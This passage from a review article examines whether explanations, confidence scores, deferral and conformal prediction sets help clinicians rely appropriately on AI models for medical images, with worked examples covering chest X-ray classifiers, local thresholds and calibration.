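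A dermatologist who becomes more confident may spare a patient a biopsy if the diagnosis is correct, but may fail to consult a colleague if it is wrong. Confidence therefore needs to follow accuracy. Among the primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with GPT-4V's explanations, even though those explanations improved accuracy the least. An explanation can thus help doctors judge which cases need a second opinion even if it doesn't make their own diagnoses more accurate.

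The usual way of studying explanations doesn't distinguish between trust in a good model and trust in a bad one. Ud Din and colleagues found that 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence reported an increase, and they counted these increases as positive results. That standard would also count an explanation as successful if it made doctors trust a bad model.

### From reader studies to patients

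Nearly all of this evidence comes from people reading selected cases on a screen. Only four of Ud Din and colleagues' 51 studies tested explanations in a clinic with real or nearly real patient encounters. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw a model's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study reported better diagnosis at three centres, so explained advice can affect real decisions, at least in some settings.

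A model may fail to change a physician's decision in an emergency department for many reasons. One is that the physician also has the patient's history, symptoms and test results, which may already settle the diagnosis. In an online experiment, the model is often the only source of information besides the image. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study saw one photograph and weren't told even the patient's age, so a prediction that was right 79% of the time could triple their accuracy. A similar prediction would probably add much less during an ordinary appointment.

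### Where the trials agree and conflict

| Study | Readers and task | Explanation, and what it was compared with | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists, written cases with scans | Step-by-step rationale, with a short diagnosis | Followed somewhat more often | Followed about equally often |
| Chest X-ray study of 2022 | Radiologists and other physicians | Boxes, with example images | More accurate | No clear difference |
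| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians, respiratory failure | Image-based explanation, with the prediction alone | Better than unaided | No clear difference |
| Gaube and colleagues | Radiologists and novices, head scans | Annotations, with the prediction alone and with no AI | Rejected less often | Less harmful overall than rejecting right advice |
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care physicians, skin photographs | Written explanation, with the prediction alone | No clear benefit | Little change from very low accuracy |
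| Song and colleagues | Ten readers, chest images | Better rationales, with worse ones | Rejected less often | Accepted more often |

The trials mostly agree that correct advice helps and that explanations do not reliably protect professionals from wrong advice. They conflict over whether an explanation adds anything to the output, possibly because readers can verify some explanations more easily than others. An annotation on a head scan marks something a physician can recognise as blood. But a heatmap over a mole marks what the dermatologist was already looking at, and a paragraph about irregular borders may describe a harmless mole as convincingly as a melanoma.

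Differences in verification may also explain the mixed results for example images. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations are more promising than heatmaps because readers have to compare cases actively. But example images did worse than boxes in the chest X-ray study, and similar images gave Xu and colleagues' physicians no clear advantage over the prediction alone. The largest study behind Ud Din and colleagues' conclusion tested 118 non-experts, and its measures included trust and satisfaction. In another, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Comparing cases may help only readers who know which similarities matter. The dog breeds, for example, looked alike to lay people.

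Trials also differ in when doctors see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, since early advice may anchor their judgment. The share of deferential physicians rose by 19 percentage points when GPT-4V's explanations came first, although that measure is unreliable and the order did not significantly affect final accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which suggestions improved accuracy only if physicians received them before forming their own hypotheses. Both can be true, because early advice has more influence whether it is right or wrong.

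A trial could isolate the effect of a written rationale by giving every group the same diagnoses but showing the rationale to only half of the groups. Researchers would then need a rationale for a diagnosis that is already fixed. Xu and colleagues similarly had GPT-4V explain another network's predictions, but GPT-4V had no access to how that network had reached them. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 reason before giving each diagnosis, which made the rationale more likely to be faithful but also changed the diagnoses. A cleaner alternative would be to generate every diagnosis by step-by-step reasoning and hide the reasoning from half of the doctors.

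## Knowing when to rely on an output

The trials measured how advice affects professionals on average, but a radiologist has to decide what to do with a single output. She can accept it, check it herself or ignore it, and to choose well she needs to know how likely it is to be wrong. Failure detection is the task of identifying which individual outputs are probably wrong without knowing the true label.

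The heatmap and the model's confidence are two widely available aids. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named them as the most essential information about a finding on a chest X-ray, but disagreed about which mattered more. One said she looked mainly at the heatmap.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, compared the two aids directly. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both on 25,554 other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi (the VinDr-CXR collection). Each model checked every X-ray for up to 12 findings, making 303,768 yes-or-no decisions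 in total. Between 47% and 66% of the findings reported as present were wrong, depending on the model and site, so a warning would have been useful.

To test heatmaps without asking people, they needed a number for how plausible each map was. They used anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map's importance inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If 60% of a map's importance lies in a region that covers 40% of the image, the enrichment is E = 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. A map that is equally bright everywhere has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's size matters because hospitals frame the chest differently, which changes how much of the image the region covers.

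They measured confidence by the margin, which is how far the model's score lies from the threshold for reporting the finding. The failure-detection score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision has a larger margin than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct decisions have margins of 3 and 1, and two wrong decisions have margins of 2 and 0.5. The correct decision has the larger margin in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Ranking the decisions at random would give 0.5 on average.

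The table gives the scores for flags. The combined detector combines the margin with the agreement between the model's outputs for the X-ray and its mirror image. Chapagai and colleagues fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment and once without.

| Model and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Combined, without enrichment | Combined, with enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
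| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| ViT, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment alone was close to guessing, except for the DenseNet in Hanoi. Adding it to the combined detector never raised the score for flags by more than 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011. Confidence was a better signal than enrichment at every site, though still modest.

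In Hanoi, the DenseNet raised 1,160 flags, of which 56.6% were false. The false share was 42.1% (about 244 of 580) in the half with the largest margins and 50.3% (about 292 of 580) in the half with the highest enrichment. But the half with the smallest margins also contained about 168 correct flags, so it is better to check low-confidence flags than to discard them.

### Why the relation reversed

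In Hanoi, enrichment made the DenseNet's combined detector worse. Among NIH flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. But in Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often right. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change, so it was not specific to Grad-CAM.

Chapagai and colleagues think much of the reversal comes from the mix of findings. At the NIH, the DenseNet's maps had a median enrichment of 1.94 for cardiomegaly and 1.44 for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. Suppose that 30% of cardiomegaly flags and 50% of infiltration flags are right at one hospital, and 60% and 30% at another. High enrichment would then go with errors at the first hospital and with correct flags at the second, even if it couldn't help distinguish right from wrong flags for the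 same finding. The data fit this explanation, because within most findings enrichment did about as well as guessing. Refitting the detector with labels from Hanoi corrected the direction but didn't clearly improve the detection of wrong flags.

Enrichment was more informative about findings that the DenseNet missed. The maps for these findings were more concentrated than those for correct negatives, probably because the model had detected real evidence but not enough to cross the threshold. Using enrichment improved the score for missed findings by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi when the detector was refitted with local labels, but by almost nothing when the detector was fitted at the NIH.

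Enrichment is a crude measure of plausibility. The chest region includes both lungs and the heart, so a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the disease. Fewer than 3% of the DenseNet's flags had an enrichment below 1, which left little for the detector to pick up. A radiologist might recognise errors that this measure misses, but the study included no human readers. The NIH labels came from written reports, so some flags counted as wrong in that dataset were probably right. Even so, explanations did little to protect doctors from wrong advice in the trials, which makes it less likely that doctors would have used these maps much better.

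### A heatmap that repeats the score

For some networks, part of the reason is mathematical. DenseNet-121 averages each of its final feature maps before the last layer computes the class score. Let Aₖ(i,j) be the value of map k at cell (i,j), wₖ its weight for the class, b a constant, and Z the number of cells. The score is

z = b + Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

The order in which one adds the terms doesn't matter, so one can first add up the feature maps at each cell and then average over the cells:

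z − b = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i,j)

M is the class activation map, and Grad-CAM shows its positive part. The map's average equals the score minus a constant, b. If a map has four cells with values 4, 1, 0 and −1, its average is 1, and with b = −0.5 the score is 0.5. Moving the 4 from the heart to the shoulder would leave the score unchanged.

A map only spreads the evidence behind a score over the image, so its total brightness can't confirm the score, though a radiologist may take a bright map as a second reason to believe the output. The map does add the location of the evidence, which for flags was almost unrelated to confidence. Location could have helped to identify errors, but a false flag usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease. For example, if a classifier mistakes a normal heart for an enlarged one, the map will cover the heart just as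 it would if the output were right.

The identity doesn't apply to the vision transformer, which has no such averaging step. The transformer's heatmaps didn't help either, whether they came from Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, so the derivation explains only part of the result.

### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

A model can also rank patients well and still give outputs that nobody should act on. At Stanford, the DenseNet scored a patient with edema (fluid in the lungs) higher than a patient without it 83% of the time. But with the thresholds Chapagai and colleagues had tuned on NIH data, its sensitivity (the share of true cases it reported) fell from 0.424 to 0.008. It found one of the 121 X-rays with edema, and the vision transformer found none.

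For example, suppose the threshold set at the training hospital is 0.50. At a new hospital, two patients with edema score 0.45 and 0.40, and two without it score 0.30 and 0.10. The ranking is perfect, but the classifier misses both cases of edema because every score is below 0.50. A threshold of 0.35 would catch both with no false positives.

To set a local threshold, a hospital would:

1. Have radiologists label a sample of its own X-rays.
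2. Count the missed cases and false alarms at each possible threshold.
3. Choose the threshold with the most acceptable balance between them.
4. Check the choice on other local patients.

Each finding needs its own threshold. The vision transformer's sensitivity for atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue, rose from 0.495 at the NIH to 0.700 at Stanford, so lowering every threshold to detect more edema would have added false alarms for other findings. Rare findings also require a large sample. Only 16 of the 720 Stanford X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so detecting or missing one changed the measured sensitivity by more than six percentage points.

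### Turning confidence into a probability

A threshold gives the same answer for every patient who scores above it, but a doctor who knows the probability of disease can weigh it against the consequences of being wrong. If missing a disease is four times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, she should order the test whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory* (2025) similarly suggests using calibrated outputs to choose between immediate action, further tests and monitoring.

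This works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) define a model as calibrated if, for example, events to which it assigns a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time. Neural networks convert their final outputs into scores that look like probabilities, but this conversion doesn't ensure that the scores are calibrated.

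A developer can check calibration by grouping labelled cases by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives 100 diagnoses with 90% confidence, but only 70 are right. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw score by a constant before converting it to a confidence. Here, 90% confidence corresponds to a raw score of 2.20. Dividing that by 2.6 gives 0.85, which converts to 70%. The developer chooses the constant that works best across all labelled cases, then tests it on new ones.

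For a yes-or-no classifier, this correction keeps the outputs in the same order. It can show a radiologist that she should trust an output less than its original score suggested, but it can't make the classifier better at ranking its right outputs above its wrong ones. Calibration also holds only on average. If half of the patients with a score of 70% have pacemakers, the classifier could be right for 50% of them and 90% of the others. Hullman and colleagues note that calibrating a model for many overlapping groups at once usually takes more data than is practical.

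People may also learn to correct for a miscalibrated score themselves. In the experiments in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants learned through repeated experience to adjust how they interpreted an AI's confidence. In the paper's model, people update after each trial both their baseline trust in the AI and how strongly they respond to its stated confidence. This learning requires feedback, so a radiologist who rarely hears whether a diagnosis was right has less opportunity to learn.

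In the chest imaging study by Song and colleagues, the language model's confidence was strongly associated with readers making good use of its suggestions (odds ratio 3.82), according to AuntMinnie. But the study didn't vary confidence at random, and a model may be more confident on cases that are also easier for people.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Confidence can also determine who makes the decision. In deferral, or selective prediction, the system gives an output only when it is confident enough and otherwise leaves the case to a person. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases for which the system gives an output, and risk, the share of those outputs that are wrong.

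Suppose a developer sorts a model's outputs on ten labelled cases from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth are wrong.

| Outputs the system gives | Coverage | Wrong outputs among them | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| First 7 | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| All 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |

A hospital that tolerates a risk of 15% would use the seventh output's confidence as the cut-off and send cases with lower confidence to a radiologist. In practice, the hospital would need far more than ten cases to set the cut-off.

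The curve depends on how well the confidence score orders the cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes that, in large comparisons of image classifiers, simple confidence scores have repeatedly proved hard to beat once the classifiers are well trained. But classifiers also make some errors with high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that a network's internal features for an image can change while its confidence stays almost the same. Their method also checks whether the features are typical of the predicted class. It matched or improved on ordinary confidence in 382 of 385 tests with shifted images, and helped most where confidence was unreliable. Like a heatmap, the method uses information from inside the network, but it compares that information with the same kind of information from other images instead of showing it to a person.

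RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a promising test of deferral on 41,469 breast screening examinations from Utrecht. When the model was certain, its reading alone determined whether the woman was recalled for further tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images as usual. Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center set the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

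The model was certain about 38% of the examinations. Letting it decide those and having radiologists read the rest would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard reading by two radiologists, and recalled almost the same share of women. The model also ranked examinations better when it was certain, with an area under the curve of 0.96, compared with 0.87 when it was uncertain. However, it would have confidently dismissed one cancer that screening had found. Verboom and colleagues calculated these results from past examinations, so they had to assume that radiologists would read the remaining images exactly as they had before.

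### How people respond when a model defers

That assumption may be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read three cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw a notice that the model deferred to the clinician in place of each wrong prediction.

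The table covers the predictions that the system withheld or would have withheld, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | Right treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but did not get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI shows all its predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it was not. Or the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group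 also contained more physicians.

Clinicians always read the cases without AI first, so tiredness could have contributed to the missed treatments in both groups. The setup also favored deferral, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to rely on something like confidence and would leave some wrong predictions on the screen.

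### Offering a set of answers

A system that is unsure doesn't have to choose between a single diagnosis and silence. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital wants the set to contain the right diagnosis for 80% of patients. It can proceed as follows:

1. Take labelled cases that the model has not trained on. This example uses nine.
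2. For each case, subtract the probability the model gave the right diagnosis from 1. A high result means that the right answer surprised the model. Suppose the results are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95.
3. Compute 0.80 × (9 + 1) = 8 and take the eighth smallest result, 0.75, as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose result is at most 0.75, which means a probability of at least 0.25.

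If the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to pneumonia, 0.30 to heart failure and 0.15 to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure. The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the nine others, her result is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. The model's probabilities need not be calibrated, though a poor model will produce large sets.

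The 80% is an average over patients and labelled samples. Hullman and colleagues stress that it is not the probability that this patient's set is right. For example, if sets are right 85% of the time for the 90% of patients with a common form of a disease, but only 35% for the other 10%, the average is still 80%. The set also doesn't show which of its members is most likely, so the doctor needs some other way to choose.

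Experiments on whether conformal prediction sets help people have had mixed results. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) found in a randomized trial that the sets made people more accurate. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) found that the sets were no better than a single label or a list of fixed length for easy images, but helped somewhat for images unlike the training data, especially when the sets were small.

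Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation*, gave 62 cardiologists either one suggested reading of an ECG or a set of readings. Those who received sets were more accurate, mainly on complex cases and among cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. Adding a written explanation specific to the case improved accuracy further. But the researchers only simulated the AI system, so the result is stronger evidence for showing several answers than for conformal prediction as a statistical method.

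These findings seem to conflict with the trial in which GPT-4's list of five diagnoses led radiologists to follow wrong advice. One difference is that GPT-4 always listed five, so the list's length did not indicate the model's confidence. A conformal set can be longer when a case is less clear, but its extra members can still mislead. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared such sets with several experts' labels for each image and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones.

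Prediction sets are least useful when there are few possible answers. If a classifier can report only "normal" or "enlarged heart", a set containing both rules out neither. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) also advises against using conformal prediction to decide which cases to defer, because other methods suit that task better.

### When the data change

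Local thresholds, calibration, deferral cut-offs and conformal sets depend on a labelled sample that resembles future patients. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine and the model starts giving lower probabilities to the right diagnoses, conformal sets that contained the right diagnosis for 80% of patients might contain it for only 60%, while their stated coverage would still be 80%. Some conformal methods adjust for such changes, but they need either information about how the data have shifted or the true diagnoses of recent patients.

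A hospital therefore needs new labelled cases, and often more than it has. To show with 95% confidence that a system makes a severe error in fewer than 1% of severe cases, it needs at least 299 severe cases, even if the system makes no severe errors on them, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of 5%, 59 cases would be enough. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) reports this problem in three medical imaging settings. It could certify an overall limit of 5% for its COVID-19 and skin lesion data, but could not certify 1% in any setting. It needed even more cases than this calculation suggests because it tested several claims at once.

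Labelled cases are scarce, so how a hospital uses them matters. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using them to reset thresholds and confidence scores rather than to calibrate a check based on heatmaps. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* raises another option, using them to train a better classifier. For the DenseNet at Stanford, resetting the edema threshold would be the obvious first step, since the model already ranked those patients fairly well.
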